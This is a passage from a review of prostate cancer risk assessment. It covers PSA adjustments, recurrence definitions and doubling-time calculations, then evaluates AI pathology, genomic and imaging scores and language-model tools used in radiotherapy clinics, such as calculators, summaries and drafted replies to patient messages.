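The correction is also approximate. Fifty per cent is an average, and the fall takes months to develop, so doubling the PSA of a man who started finasteride three weeks ago would give too high a value. A worse error is to correct the value twice. If a urologist's letter says "PSA 12.4" and that figure has already been doubled, a later reader who sees finasteride in the medication list may double it again to 24.8, and the man would be classed as high risk because of the mistake.

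### PSA density

PSA density is PSA in ng/mL divided by prostate volume in cubic centimetres, which adjusts for the extra PSA that a large prostate makes. It is not in the risk table, but Eastham and colleagues consider it an important part of assessing risk, because men on active surveillance with a density of 0.15 or more are more likely to have a higher grade on a later biopsy. They warn against making decisions on a threshold alone.

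One reason for caution is that the measured volume depends on the method. In a series of 640 men that the EAU panel cites, ultrasound through the rectum gave volumes 8% smaller on average than MRI. A man with a PSA of 7.1 and an MRI volume of 48 cubic centimetres has a density of 0.148. An ultrasound volume 8% smaller would raise it to 0.161, above the threshold. Finasteride lowers density less than it lowers PSA because it also shrinks the prostate. Doubling the PSA and then dividing by the shrunken volume would therefore make the density too high.

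### After radiotherapy

Radiotherapy leaves the prostate in place, so PSA falls slowly and may take three years or more to reach its lowest value, the nadir. The usual threshold for recurrence, 2 ng/mL above the nadir, is called the Phoenix definition. Here is a man with a test every six months:

| Months since the lowest value | PSA (ng/mL) | Rise above the lowest value | Meets Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|
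| 0 | 0.4 | – | No |
| 6 | 1.1 | 0.7 | No |
| 12 | 1.8 | 1.4 | No |
| 18 | 2.6 | 2.2 | Yes |

His threshold is 0.4 + 2 = 2.4, and he crosses it at the fourth test. The calculation depends on having the true nadir. If the 0.4 is in another hospital's records and the available series starts at 1.1, the threshold becomes 3.1 and he would be classed as having no recurrence.

The definition comes from a 2005 consensus conference in Phoenix, Arizona, reported in *Defining biochemical failure following radiotherapy with or without hormonal therapy*. It replaced a 1996 rule that required three consecutive rises and set the date of failure halfway between the nadir and the first rise. This man's recurrence dates from month 18 under the Phoenix definition but would date from month 3 under the old rule. The panel dropped the old rule as the standard because it was not linked to clinical progression,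 worked poorly in men on hormone treatment, and biased recurrence statistics by backdating failure. Someone who reads "PSA failure" in an old note or trial needs to know which rule applied. The wording still varies slightly, as the consensus panel counts a rise of exactly 2 ng/mL, while the EAU guideline requires a rise of more than 2 ng/mL.

### Temporary rises

Suppose the man in the table had a seed implant, and his next three results are 1.5, 0.6 and 0.3 without further treatment. He had a bounce, a temporary rise in PSA that resolves by itself. No formula could have identified it from the first four results.

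Bounces are common after brachytherapy. *PSA Dynamics, Bounce, and Biochemical Recurrence Definitions After Low-Dose-Rate Brachytherapy* (Kahchiev, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 143 publications and found bounces, defined as a rise of at least 0.2 ng/mL, in roughly 30% to 50% of men with permanent seed implants. The typical bounce starts about a year and a half after the implant, lasts about a year and stays below 1 ng/mL. But up to 18% of bounces exceed 2 ng/mL, and these account for nearly half of all early rises that meet the Phoenix definition of recurrence. The timing of a rise is the best clue to whether it is a bounce or a recurrence, and bounces are more common in younger men.

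Other forms of radiation cause PSA bounces too. *Does PSA Nadir + 2 ng/mL Always Indicate Biochemical Recurrence?* followed 171 men with high-risk cancer after carbon ion treatment. Eighteen met the Phoenix definition, and in six of them PSA then fell spontaneously. The numbers are small, but treating all 18 immediately would have meant treating some men for a recurrence they didn't have. In *Prostate-Specific Antigen Bounce after 125I Brachytherapy Using Stranded Seeds with Intraoperative Optimization*, doctors responded to large rises by asking about symptoms of prostatitis, treating it if they suspected it, and repeating tests and imaging before deciding that the cancer had returned.

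ADT can produce a similar pattern. It lowers PSA faster than radiation alone does, so a very low value during ADT partly reflects the drug. After ADT stops, testosterone usually rises above the suppressed range within 6 to 15 months, and PSA from the remaining healthy tissue can rise with it. Kahchiev and colleagues warn that doctors can mistake this rise for a bounce or an early recurrence.

The Phoenix definition can also be too slow to detect recurrence. ESTRO's *Refining the definition of biochemical failure in the era of SBRT* (2022) points out that the definition came from conventional courses of radiotherapy, which leave higher PSA nadirs than stereotactic treatment, with its larger doses per session. If a man's PSA falls to 0.1 ng/mL after five sessions, it has to rise 21-fold, to 2.1, before it meets the definition. *Should we redefine the Phoenix criteria for biochemical recurrence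 after primary radiotherapy?* describes a growing view that the definition is inadequate now that scans can find smaller recurrences. For seed implants, Kahchiev and colleagues suggest using Phoenix for the first four years and a fixed limit of 0.2 ng/mL after that. They offer this as a hypothesis to test, so it isn't ready for clinical use.

### After surgery

Surgery removes the whole prostate, so PSA should be undetectable within about two months. *Long-Term Clinical Outcomes of Radical Prostatectomy Versus Image-Guided and Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy* uses a common definition of recurrence, a PSA of at least 0.2 ng/mL confirmed by a second test. The EAU panel finds that a PSA above 0.4 ng/mL and rising best predicts metastases, but sets no firm threshold for treatment. It advises offering early radiotherapy after two consecutive rises.

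A PSA of 0.4 is therefore a good result after radiotherapy but a probable recurrence after surgery. Applying the Phoenix definition to a man whose prostate has been removed could delay his treatment until his PSA passes 2, even though radiotherapy to the area might have worked much earlier. The mistake is easiest to make with men who had surgery first and radiotherapy later, because a short summary may mention only the radiotherapy.

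### Doubling time

Once PSA is rising, its speed helps to show how dangerous the recurrence is. Doubling time is the number of months PSA takes to double if it grows by a constant percentage. With two results, the formula is:

doubling time = ln 2 × interval ÷ (ln later PSA − ln earlier PSA)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If a man's PSA after surgery rises from 0.4 to 1.0 in 9 months, the difference in logarithms is ln 1.0 − ln 0.4 = 0 − (−0.916) = 0.916. Since ln 2 is 0.693, the doubling time is 0.693 × 9 ÷ 0.916, or 6.8 months.

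If someone dates the first result six months too early, the interval becomes 15 months and the doubling time 11.3 months, even though both PSA values are correct. This mistake is easy to make because 03/09/2025 means 3 September in Britain and 9 March in the United States, almost six months apart.

Even with the right dates, two results are a weak basis for a doubling time. If each value could be off by 15%, this man's true doubling time could be anywhere from 5.1 to 10.2 months. The EAU guideline recommends at least three results, preferably four or more weeks apart and all from the past twelve months, with a straight line fitted through their logarithms. But a third result doesn't remove the error caused by a wrong date. If the man also had a PSA of 0.6 at four months, the fitted doubling time would still be 6.8 months with the right dates, but 11.9 months with the first result misdated.

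Doubling time also depends on which results are included. The EAU panel cites a study that found more than 20 definitions of doubling time and of PSA velocity, the yearly increase in ng/mL. In the radiotherapy series above, a line through all four values (0.4, 1.1, 1.8 and 2.6) gives a doubling time of 6.8 months, while a line through the three from the last twelve months gives 9.7 months.

### The nine-month cut-off

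A PSA doubling time of 6.8 months instead of 9.7 can decide whether a man is offered a drug. The EMBARK trial enrolled 1,068 men whose PSA was rising after surgery or radiotherapy, with a doubling time of nine months or less. Their PSA also had to be at least 1 ng/mL after surgery, with or without later radiotherapy, or at least 2 ng/mL above the nadir after radiotherapy alone. The trial randomised them to leuprolide (a form of ADT), enzalutamide (which blocks the action of testosterone), or both.

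After five years, 87.3% of men on enzalutamide plus leuprolide were alive without metastases, compared with 71.4% on leuprolide alone. At eight years, 78.9% of men on the combination were alive, compared with 69.5% on leuprolide alone. Enzalutamide alone delayed metastases but did not clearly improve survival. The EAU guideline now strongly recommends offering the combination to men like those in the trial, if conventional scans show no metastases.

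The man whose PSA rose from 0.4 to 1.0 in 9 months qualifies on both counts. If the first result is dated six months too early, he no longer qualifies and could miss a treatment that improves survival. A three-month error is enough to exclude him, because the interval becomes 12 months and the doubling time 9.1, just over the limit. Software that enforced the twelve-month rule would reject the first result as too old with the six-month error, but would accept it with the three-month error. A date error in the other direction can make a slow recurrence look fast and expose a man to two drugs he may not need.

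There is another boundary at 12 months. The EAU panel recommends against ADT for men without metastases whose doubling time is over 12 months, and it classes a recurrence after surgery as high risk if the doubling time is a year or less or the Grade Group is 4 or 5. A seven-month error would give this man a doubling time of 12.1 months, and the advice would be to withhold ADT altogether.

### How language models handle these calculations

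Much of the recent evidence comes from MedCalc-Bench, a test in which a model reads a patient's note and calculates one of 55 medical scores or formulas. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) found that models that had to recall the formula themselves made three main kinds of error: they got logarithms and powers slightly wrong, took values from the wrong hospital admission, or used a different version of the formula from the one the test expected. Any of these errors could make a calculated PSA doubling time wrong.

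Krohn-Grimberghe removed most of the difficulty by putting the formula in the prompt, which raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, from 51.9% to 81.5% on 1,100 questions. GPT-5.2-Thinking, with search and other tools, solved 140 of the 198 questions that the weaker model still got wrong with its best prompt. Its overall accuracy would be about 95% to 97% if it could also solve every question the weaker model got right, which is plausible but untested.

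An answer that this benchmark marks correct may still not be accurate enough for a treatment cut-off. For formulas, the benchmark accepts any answer within 5% of the right one. If a man's true doubling time is 8.8 months, an answer of 9.2 would pass, although it would wrongly place him above the EMBARK limit.

Code removes this kind of imprecision. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write a program for each of the 55 calculators. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, read each note and filled in the inputs, and the program did the calculation. This gave the right answer in 86.73% of cases, compared with 69.46% when a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B did everything itself. The gain doesn't depend on this exact arrangement, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.24% in a separate evaluation by writing and running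 its own code.

The small model extracted 97.47% of inputs correctly, but a calculation usually needs several, and one wrong input can make the answer wrong. Of the 146 remaining wrong answers, 80 involved a wrong input. In the other 66, the inputs were right, but the error came from the program or from how it rounded, handled dates or formatted the answer. The gap between correct inputs and correct answers was widest for date calculations. One program looked for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", so it converted hydrocortisone doses with the wrong factor.

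A faulty program repeats its error for every patient the error applies to, so someone has to test each program. Zhong and colleagues checked each one on only eight random examples. *AgentMD* reports that language models wrote over 2,000 risk calculators from published abstracts, and that a sample of 100 passed 91.6% of their tests. People make such errors too. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 in the benchmark's own calculators, including a misspelling that removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it.

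Results can be much better with tested calculators. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes a 2025 evaluation by Goodell and colleagues in which purpose-built calculators cut wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based agents and from 88% to 16% for LLaMA-based agents.

Finding the inputs in a whole record is harder than reading them from one note. In *MedMCP-Calc* (2026), 23 models received loosely worded requests and had to search a database of patient records before calculating. Claude Opus 4.5 got 33.92% of the calculations right. Models invented medical knowledge, made arithmetic errors and sometimes failed to use the tools they had. *HEARTS* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on health measurements over time and found that they relied on simple shortcuts and did worse as the time patterns became more complex.

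None of these studies tested PSA series, which are short and simple compared with most of the data in *HEARTS*. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores don't show the best that current models can do. A better model would probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but there is little reason to accept any when a few lines of code can calculate a doubling time exactly.

### Dividing the work

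PSA results from the hospital's own laboratory already have a date and a unit in fixed fields, so code can read them directly without a language model copying them. The code can find the nadir, apply the right threshold and fit the doubling time. It should give a doubling time only when there are at least three results, and show which ones it used. Undetectable results need their own rule, because the laboratory may report "<0.1", and a program that turns this into zero cannot take its logarithm.

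A language model is more useful for finding facts missing from the laboratory table. It can search letters for results from other hospitals and for the dates of surgery, radiotherapy, infections, finasteride and ADT. It should quote the source sentence for each fact so that a person can check it, and flag a date such as 03/09/2025 as ambiguous instead of choosing one interpretation.

These facts can change how a correct calculation should be interpreted. Suppose the man whose PSA rose from 0.4 to 1.0 had radiotherapy with ADT, not surgery, and stopped the ADT a year ago. His doubling time is still 6.8 months, but his PSA is only 0.6 above its lowest recorded value, and recovering testosterone may explain the rise. The next step would be to repeat the PSA test and measure his testosterone at the same time.

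## Adding AI pathology, genomic and imaging scores to the risk group

Even when every input is correct, men in the same risk group can have very different prognoses. Zelic, Westerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Adaption of the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center Nomograms*, studied 31,106 Swedish men who had surgery for localised prostate cancer and modelled each man's risk of dying of the disease within ten years. In one of their examples, a man of 66 with a T2 tumour, Gleason 4 + 3, a PSA of 0.5 ng/mL and cancer in 1 of 12 cores had a predicted risk of 0.47%. A man of 68 with the same stage and grade, but a PSA of 11 ng/mL and cancer in all 12 cores, had a predicted risk of 19%, about 40 times as high.

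Both men were intermediate risk, and both fall in the unfavourable subgroup because they have Grade Group 3 cancer. The AUA/ASTRO guideline therefore doesn't distinguish between them, and advises four to six months of ADT with radiotherapy for either. The risk groups also overlap in predicted risk, which ranged from 0.03% to 4.0% in low-risk men and from 0.08% to 60% in high-risk men. Some high-risk men had a lower predicted risk than the typical low-risk man (0.51%).

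These figures are predictions, and the model slightly overestimated the highest risks. They also come from men who had surgery, so they can't be used to predict outcomes after radiotherapy. But the model produced this spread without slide images or gene tests, using only data already in the record. It did so mainly by using the actual PSA and core counts instead of grouping them by fixed thresholds. A new test that beats the risk groups may be recovering information lost when patients were sorted into those groups, so a good nomogram is a harder and fairer comparison.

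### Artera's biopsy model

A pathology report reduces a biopsy to a grade and a few measurements, but a model sold by the California company Artera also uses an image of the slide. A laboratory scans the stained tissue, and a neural network converts the image into numerical features. The model combines these with clinical variables such as age, PSA, T stage and Gleason score to produce a risk score. It learns which image features matter from patients' later outcomes, without anyone specifying them in advance.

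Esteva and colleagues described the original version in *Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning* (2022). They used slides from 5,654 men in five randomised radiotherapy trials, with a median follow-up of 11.4 years. In men held back from training, the model was a relative 9.2% to 14.6% better than the NCCN groups at separating good from bad outcomes.

A clinic needs cut-offs to turn a score into a risk group. In *Prostate Cancer Risk Stratification in NRG Oncology Phase III Randomized Trials* (2024), Tward, Huang and colleagues set them at a 3% and a 10% risk of distant metastasis within ten years. Their cohort had 9,787 men from eight phase 3 trials, but the evaluation covered only 2,486 of them, according to Healio's *AI significantly improves risk classification for prostate cancer metastasis* (2024).

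| Group | Share of men under NCCN | Share of men under the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30.4% | 43.5% |
| Intermediate | 25.5% | 34.6% |
| High | 44.1% | 21.8% |

The model moved 1,039 men, or 42%, to a different risk group. It split NCCN's high-risk group, in which 16.6% of men had metastases within ten years, into three groups with ten-year rates of 3.4%, 8.2% and 26.3%. The model's low-risk group was larger than NCCN's and had a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.7%. Tward and colleagues call these two rates comparable, and the confidence intervals overlap, but men in the larger group may have a somewhat higher risk.

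The 3.4% rate of metastasis among high-risk men with a low AI score does not show that they can skip ADT. All the men in these trials were treated, many with ADT, and these men might have done worse with less treatment. The comparison also used NCCN's three broad groups, which are easier to outperform than its finer subgroups. ArteraAI had a stake in the result, as the paper's authors included Felix Feng and Timothy Showalter, whom the company identified in a 2024 release as its co-founder and its chief medical officer.

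### Prognosis and benefit from ADT

A prognostic score estimates how likely a man is to have a poor outcome, while a predictive score estimates whether a particular treatment will work better for him than for other men. Doctors can use both when deciding on ADT, but in different ways.

Suppose ADT cut every man's risk of metastasis by a third. A man with a 27% risk would gain 9 percentage points, while a man with a 3% risk would gain 1 point for the same hot flashes and bone loss. A prognostic score would help both men decide whether to take the drug, even though it cuts their risk by the same proportion. A predictive score rests on the stronger claim that the drug's proportional effect differs between men. According to *Gene Expression Profiling, Protein Biomarkers, and Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer* (2026), a policy from the US insurer Capital Blue Cross that sets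 out NCCN's definitions, this claim needs evidence from a trial that randomised the treatment in question.

Artera has two results of this kind. The first came in 2023, when a team led by Daniel Spratt trained a separate model to predict benefit from short-term ADT. They applied it to 1,594 men from an older trial that compared radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy plus four months of ADT. In men with a positive result, ADT lowered the rate of distant metastasis by 66%. Lee, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis and Management*, report no benefit in men with a negative result. About a third of the men had a positive result, according to *(Superceded, Too Long) Artera AI Prostate Test (Documents, Links)* (2026), a blog post on the company's regulatory history.

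The second result concerns how long high-risk men should take ADT. Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on six radiotherapy trials and tested it in 1,192 men from a comparison of 4 and 28 months of ADT. In biomarker-positive men, the longer course lowered the 15-year risk of metastasis by 14 percentage points. The remaining third, who were biomarker-negative, showed no benefit, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that these men could avoid the extra 24 months.

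This is stronger evidence than most prognostic studies provide, because the trials assigned ADT at random. But both teams analysed the trials years after they ended. A finding of no benefit in a subgroup also doesn't rule out a small benefit, and the men received older radiation doses. In a talk summarised in UroToday's *APCCC 2026* (2026), Harvard radiation oncologist Jason Efstathiou adds that a model trained to predict metastasis may not predict PSA recurrence. If a man skips ADT because of a negative result, his PSA could still rise sooner than it would have with ADT.

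### Two products with almost the same name

On 31 July 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised ArteraAI Prostate. This product is easy to confuse with the ArteraAI Prostate Test, which Artera also sells and runs in its own laboratory in Florida.

| | ArteraAI Prostate | ArteraAI Prostate Test |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Pathology laboratories with an approved scanner | Artera's laboratory |
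| Inputs | Biopsy images only | Biopsy images and clinical variables |
| Outputs | Ten-year risks of metastasis and death from prostate cancer | Long-term risks, plus predicted benefit from short-term ADT |
| FDA status | Authorised | Neither cleared nor approved |

A note that describes the ADT prediction as FDA-authorised is therefore wrong. A laboratory can enter a man's PSA and stage into the authorised software, but according to the FDA decision summary, these only appear on the report and don't affect the score. The authorisation is for men aged 55 or over who have no known metastases and are candidates for curative treatment or surveillance. The FDA's letter (2025) also limits the specimen to needle biopsies taken before any treatment.

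In the FDA's main validation study of 886 men, 28.1% of those in the high category had metastases within ten years, compared with 3.3% in the low category and 8.1% overall. Only 72 of the men were African American, and in the low category their risk was 9.0%, compared with 2.9% for other men. The 9.0% figure is very uncertain because the group was so small, but a doctor may falsely reassure a Black patient by quoting the 3.3% figure. UroToday (2026) reports that higher scores from Artera's model were associated with more recurrences and metastases in native African men.

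The laboratory test has been in the NCCN guideline since at least 2024, when Urology Times (2024) reported its listing as a category 2A recommendation, meaning that the panel uniformly considered it appropriate. *NCCN reaffirms Prolaris’ prognostic value in prostate cancer* (Clarke, 2024) reported that NCCN had classed Prolaris, a rival test, as an "Advanced Tool". But in Version 3.2026, the tables for intermediate-risk disease and above list only Artera's test and Decipher, a gene test, according to an analyst's note in TipRanks' *NCCN guidelines incrementally favorable for Veracyte’s Decipher, says Guggenheim*. Because listings can change between versions, a claim that NCCN lists a test means little without a version number. By May 2026 the guideline had reached Version 5.2026, which Spratt and colleagues summarise.

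### Decipher and other genomic tests

Genomic classifiers measure how active certain genes are in the tumour. Decipher combines the activity of 22 genes into a score from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean a higher risk of metastasis and death from prostate cancer. It needs tissue from the biopsy or the removed prostate, whereas Artera's model needs only the scanned slide.

Most early studies used tissue from removed prostates, but a man choosing his first treatment has only a biopsy. The needle may miss the most aggressive part of a tumour, so a biopsy score could be too low. The evidence from biopsies has improved. Eastham and colleagues cite a study of stored biopsies from three radiotherapy trials in which Decipher scores were associated with metastases, deaths from prostate cancer and deaths from any cause after adjustment for age, PSA, grade, stage and treatment. These results support Decipher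 as a prognostic test, but they don't show that men with low scores can safely have less treatment.

Two randomised trials are testing less intensive treatment in men with low Decipher scores and more intensive treatment in men with high ones. NRG-GU010 is for men with unfavourable intermediate-risk cancer, and NRG-GU009 is for men with high-risk cancer. GU009 finished recruiting in August 2025, but its results on metastasis will take years because metastases are slow to appear.

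Gene tests differ in what they predict. Prolaris, like Decipher, estimates how aggressive the cancer is. PORTOS, a 24-gene signature, may identify men who benefit from a higher radiation dose, and PROSTOX tests for inherited markers of urinary side effects after stereotactic radiotherapy. The entry "Genomic score: high" could therefore mean an aggressive cancer or a high risk of urinary side effects.

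Decipher and Artera's test agree only moderately, so some men will get a low result from one and a high result from the other. Efstathiou argues that neither result need be wrong, because the tests measure different things. He advises choosing the test that fits the decision. Ordering both and believing the more welcome result would not do that. For a man deciding on short-term ADT, Artera's is currently the better fit because it has predictive evidence from a randomised trial.

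### Scores from MRI and PSMA PET

Imaging models are designed to get similar information from scans that many men have anyway. Some use deep learning on the whole image. Others use radiomics, in which software measures the shape, brightness and texture of a chosen region and a statistical model selects the measurements that best predict an outcome.

In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Conventional Methods for NCCN Risk Stratification*, Hassan, El Meligy and Talaat (2026) reviewed 43 studies from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that AI consistently outperformed conventional methods. They give typical AUCs of 0.85 to 0.95 for imaging models and 0.70 to 0.80 for conventional methods. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a man who has the outcome than to a man who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

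Several of these studies are very small. One PSMA PET model predicted cancer in the pelvic lymph nodes with an AUC of 0.89, but its test set had only 34 men. If a third of them had cancer in the nodes, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.75 to 1, which overlaps the conventional range. Another model's external test had 29 men. The largest PSMA PET study in the review, with 1,404 scans, also had one of the weakest results. Its best model detected local recurrence with about 77% accuracy, which the researchers considered too low for clinical use.

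Many of the outcomes apply only to men who have surgery, because radiotherapy leaves the prostate in place. For example, the models predict whether a pathologist will find tumour growth outside the removed prostate, or whether PSA will still be detectable six to eight weeks after the operation. These models might still identify aggressive disease in men who choose radiotherapy, but that needs testing. In one study in the review, of 187 men who had brachytherapy, a form of radiotherapy, the tumour volume outlined by AI was associated with recurrence and metastasis.

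Performance can also drop sharply at a new hospital. One team tested a deep-learning model for detecting significant cancer on MRI in three outside groups of patients and got AUCs of 0.70, 0.73 and 0.44, the last worse than guessing. A radiomics model did better, at 0.88, 0.91 and 0.65, but its AUC was also lowest in the third group. Only a minority of the 43 studies tested their models on independent patients. Fewer than half reported calibration, which is whether 10 in 100 men with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. A model that doubled every man's predicted risk would have the same AUC but would put many men over a treatment threshold.

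"Consistently" is too strong even for the studies in Hassan and colleagues' review. In one, AI grading predicted metastasis exactly as well as pathologists' grading. In another, machine learning scored 0.78 and a standard survival model scored 0.77. Hassan and colleagues acknowledge that unfavourable results may have gone unpublished, and they recommend adding AI to the NCCN groups rather than replacing them.

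Artera's model has been tested more rigorously than most. Lee and colleagues cite external validations in 318 men with high-risk or locally advanced cancer and in 3,167 men with more advanced disease. CancerNetwork (2026) reports that the model also predicted recurrence and metastasis better than the NCCN groups in CHHiP, a phase 3 radiotherapy trial. Scores from MRI and PSMA PET have not yet had comparable validation, and there is little basis for using them to change a man's ADT.

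### Whether to order a test

Eastham and colleagues recommend against routine use of genomic tests (moderate recommendation, Grade B evidence) but accept selective use when the result might change a decision. Their examples of suitable patients are men with Gleason 6 cancer in many cores and some favourable intermediate-risk men who are considering surveillance. A favourable intermediate-risk man who has already decided on treatment is not a good candidate. The hypothetical patient from the earlier sections, who has Gleason 3 + 4 (Grade Group 2) and a PSA of 7.1, is therefore not a good candidate because he has chosen radiotherapy.

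The panel makes no formal recommendation on AI pathology, but in its section on future directions it expects AI analysis of slides to be "practice-changing" and describes Artera's test as predicting benefit from ADT. This view is noticeably more favorable than its view of Decipher, although nobody has yet shown in a prospective trial that using either test improves outcomes.

Supporters answer that the existing groups already lead to bad decisions. Tward told Healio that NCCN groups have "tremendous heterogeneity" in the outcomes that matter most, such as spread and death. Spratt, who is also first author of the NCCN summary, calls Artera's test "really transformative" on the company's *For Clinicians* page because doctors had never had a predictive marker to use in the clinic. Waiting for prospective trials also means that men who gain nothing from ADT will keep taking it in the meantime.

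Insurers disagree about the same evidence. Capital Blue Cross classed all of these tests as investigational in April 2026, noting that no study had reported changes in management in response to Artera's results. It also argues persuasively that a test is unlikely to find many low-risk men who need immediate treatment, because about 99% of the mostly low-risk men in a major surveillance trial had not died of prostate cancer after ten years. In *Gene Expression Profiling and Protein Biomarkers for Prostate Cancer*, BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina considers "ArteraAI Prostate" medically necessary for intermediate-risk men. That name alone could refer to either product.

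Efstathiou's sensible compromise is that a test should change treatment only if it changes the expected benefit, the harms or the man's preferences enough to matter. The strongest case for testing is probably a man with unfavourable intermediate-risk disease who is undecided about four to six months of ADT, perhaps because he has heart disease or thin bones. A negative result on Artera's ADT prediction could reasonably lead him to decline ADT. He doesn't need the test if he would take ADT whatever the result.

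### Reporting a score correctly

Suppose this patient, whose Gleason 3 + 4 cancer is favourable intermediate risk, has the Artera test anyway, and a language model summarises the report as "AI: low risk". His record now contains both "low risk" and "favourable intermediate risk", and a later reader might take "low risk" as a correction of his risk group. The score should have a separate field from the risk group. A usable entry would be: "ArteraAI Prostate Test, needle biopsy of 4 March 2026, before treatment, reported 20 March 2026. Ten-year risk of distant metastasis 2%. No predicted benefit from short-term ADT."

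The full product name shows which model produced the result and whether the FDA has authorised it. "Artera" alone doesn't show either, and a language model shouldn't guess them. The outcome and time span also matter, because a 2% risk of metastasis is different from a 2% risk of death. A Decipher score of 0.45 does not mean a 45% risk of any outcome.

The specimen entry should record whether the tissue came from a biopsy or a removed prostate, and any ADT the man had before it was taken. The summary should also flag a patient outside the test's intended population, such as a man of 52 with a result from the FDA-authorised software. His score may still be informative, but the FDA didn't authorise the software for men his age.

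A score can be out of date, and a summary can easily omit the dates that would show this. A man on surveillance might have a low score from a 2022 biopsy and Grade Group 3 cancer on a new biopsy in 2026. The 2022 sample may have missed the worse cancer or been taken before it developed. A summary that gives both results without dates could make the new cancer look less dangerous than it is.

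## Where clinics use language models in prostate radiotherapy

A language model's mistake matters more the closer its output is to a treatment decision. The table lists the main uses in rough order, starting with those furthest from a treatment decision.

| Use | What an error could affect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Standard names for organs on treatment plans | Research and comparisons between plans | Tests on past records |
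| Summaries of planning-scan orders | How staff carry out the scan | Tests on past orders |
| Patient education | A man's understanding of his disease and options | Small pilot |
| Replies to patients' messages | What a man does about a symptom or a drug | Tests on past messages; Epic has a built-in drafting tool |
| Grading of side effects | Follow-up care and trial results | Tests on past notes; pilot with recorded visits |
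| Summaries before a visit, with trial matching | The facts an oncologist has in mind when deciding | In daily use at three Mayo Clinic campuses |
| Outlining the tumour with help from clinical notes | Where the radiation goes | Tests on past scans |
| Treatment suggestions | The treatment itself | Tests on past records |

The visit summaries are the only one of these applications with published evidence of daily use across a whole department, and they are used close to the point of the treatment decision. Evaluators asked clinicians for their opinions of the summaries but did not count errors.

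Much of this work comes from the Mayo Clinic. Several of its tools run on RadOnc-GPT, a language-model agent that looks up a patient's records before writing. In *RadOnc-GPT*, Holmes, Hao and colleagues (2025) also used the agent to label patients' outcomes for research.

### Organ names and scan orders

Planners at different hospitals name the same organ differently, which makes old treatment plans hard to compare. Ding and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 received excerpts from a national naming standard and renamed the structures in 600 patients' plans. It correctly named 96.0% of the structures in the prostate plans. A person can check the remaining names against the image, and a mistake is unlikely to reach a patient.

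Researchers have also tested a language model on a task closer to treatment, summarising orders for the planning scan, called a CT simulation. The physician writes the order, often as free text, and a radiation therapist summarises it for the staff who carry out the next steps. The researchers ran LLaMA 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, on the hospital's own computers and gave it 607 past orders from several disease sites. They wrote the prompts with therapists, who also verified the reference summaries. The model's accuracy was above 98%, and its summaries were more consistent than the therapists'.

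The orders in the test were tidier than those in a working clinic. In *Evaluating The Performance of Using Large Language Models to Automate Summarization* (2025), the team first removed duplicate and rescheduled orders and matched each remaining order to the right scan. A deployed system would have to do that sorting too. Some of the errors came from ambiguous instructions about bolus, a layer of material placed on the skin to raise the dose near the surface. Some brain patients needed one scan with bolus and one without, which the model could not reliably work out from the order, whereas a therapist would know to ask the physician.

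### Teaching patients about their own cancer

*Personalizing Prostate Cancer Education for Patients Using an EHR-Integrated LLM Agent* (2024) describes MedEduChat, a chatbot that answers a prostate cancer patient's questions using his own records. When a question requires personal information, GPT-4o requests it, a server fetches the data from Epic or Aria, and the model explains the result in everyday language. A man who asks why he needs hormone treatment could get an answer based on his own grade and PSA.

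Ding and colleagues tested the chatbot MedEduChat with fifteen men who had non-metastatic prostate cancer. The men rated its usability at about 84 out of 100, and their confidence in managing their health rose. Three clinicians scored its answers out of 3, giving about 2.9 for correctness, 2.7 each for completeness and safety, and 2.3 for personalisation, the feature meant to distinguish it from a public chatbot. The researchers reported problems including gaps in the records, emotionally sensitive concerns and questions outside the chatbot's scope.

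Fifteen men are enough to show that patients can use the system, but too few to reveal uncommon errors. Higher confidence also does not show that the explanations were correct, because a clear but wrong one could raise it just as much.

### Drafting replies to messages

The Mayo Clinic receives about 5,000 patient messages a day. In *Retrospective Comparative Analysis of Prostate Cancer In-Basket Messages*, Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2024) collected 158 messages from 90 men with non-metastatic prostate cancer and the replies staff sent. The most common topics were side effects, medication and radiation treatment. RadOnc-GPT, running on GPT-4o, retrieved each man's records and wrote its own replies.

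The researchers shuffled the 316 replies and hid who or what had written them. Two residents graded every reply from 1 to 5 on four qualities. A chief resident reviewed 41 replies on which they disagreed by more than a point, and a prostate cancer specialist settled the last two. These are the two residents' average scores:

| Quality | RadOnc-GPT | Clinic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 4.65 |
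| Correctness | 4.33 | 4.69 |
| Clarity | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Empathy | 4.71 | 4.52 |

The abstract calls the correctness scores of RadOnc-GPT and the staff comparable, but the gap between them is wider for correctness than for any other measure in the table. RadOnc-GPT's correctness scores also varied more than the staff's, which suggests that it wrote more replies with serious flaws. The paper gives a non-significant p-value for correctness, but its appendix describes that test as a comparison between the two graders, so the p-value does not apply to the gap between the model and the staff.

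Empathy and clarity help when a worried man is waiting for an answer, and half of these men had waited nearly 12 hours or more. But they also make errors harder to spot, because a warm, well-organised reply gives a hurried reviewer little reason to open the record. Careful review was even more important here because the model was prompted to sign as the attending physician and not to advise patients to contact their provider, which removed a common safeguard from the drafts.

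The estimated time savings are too optimistic. Nurses estimated they would need an average of 6.39 minutes per message, and clinicians 3.60. Hao and colleagues calculated that a person reading at 175 words a minute would take 1.19 minutes to read both the message and the draft. They subtracted this to get savings of 5.2 minutes for nurses and 2.4 for clinicians. The calculation allows no time for editing a draft or checking it against the record. The nurses also said they would have to refer 90 of the 158 messages to a clinician, so they could hardly approve the drafts for those messages themselves.

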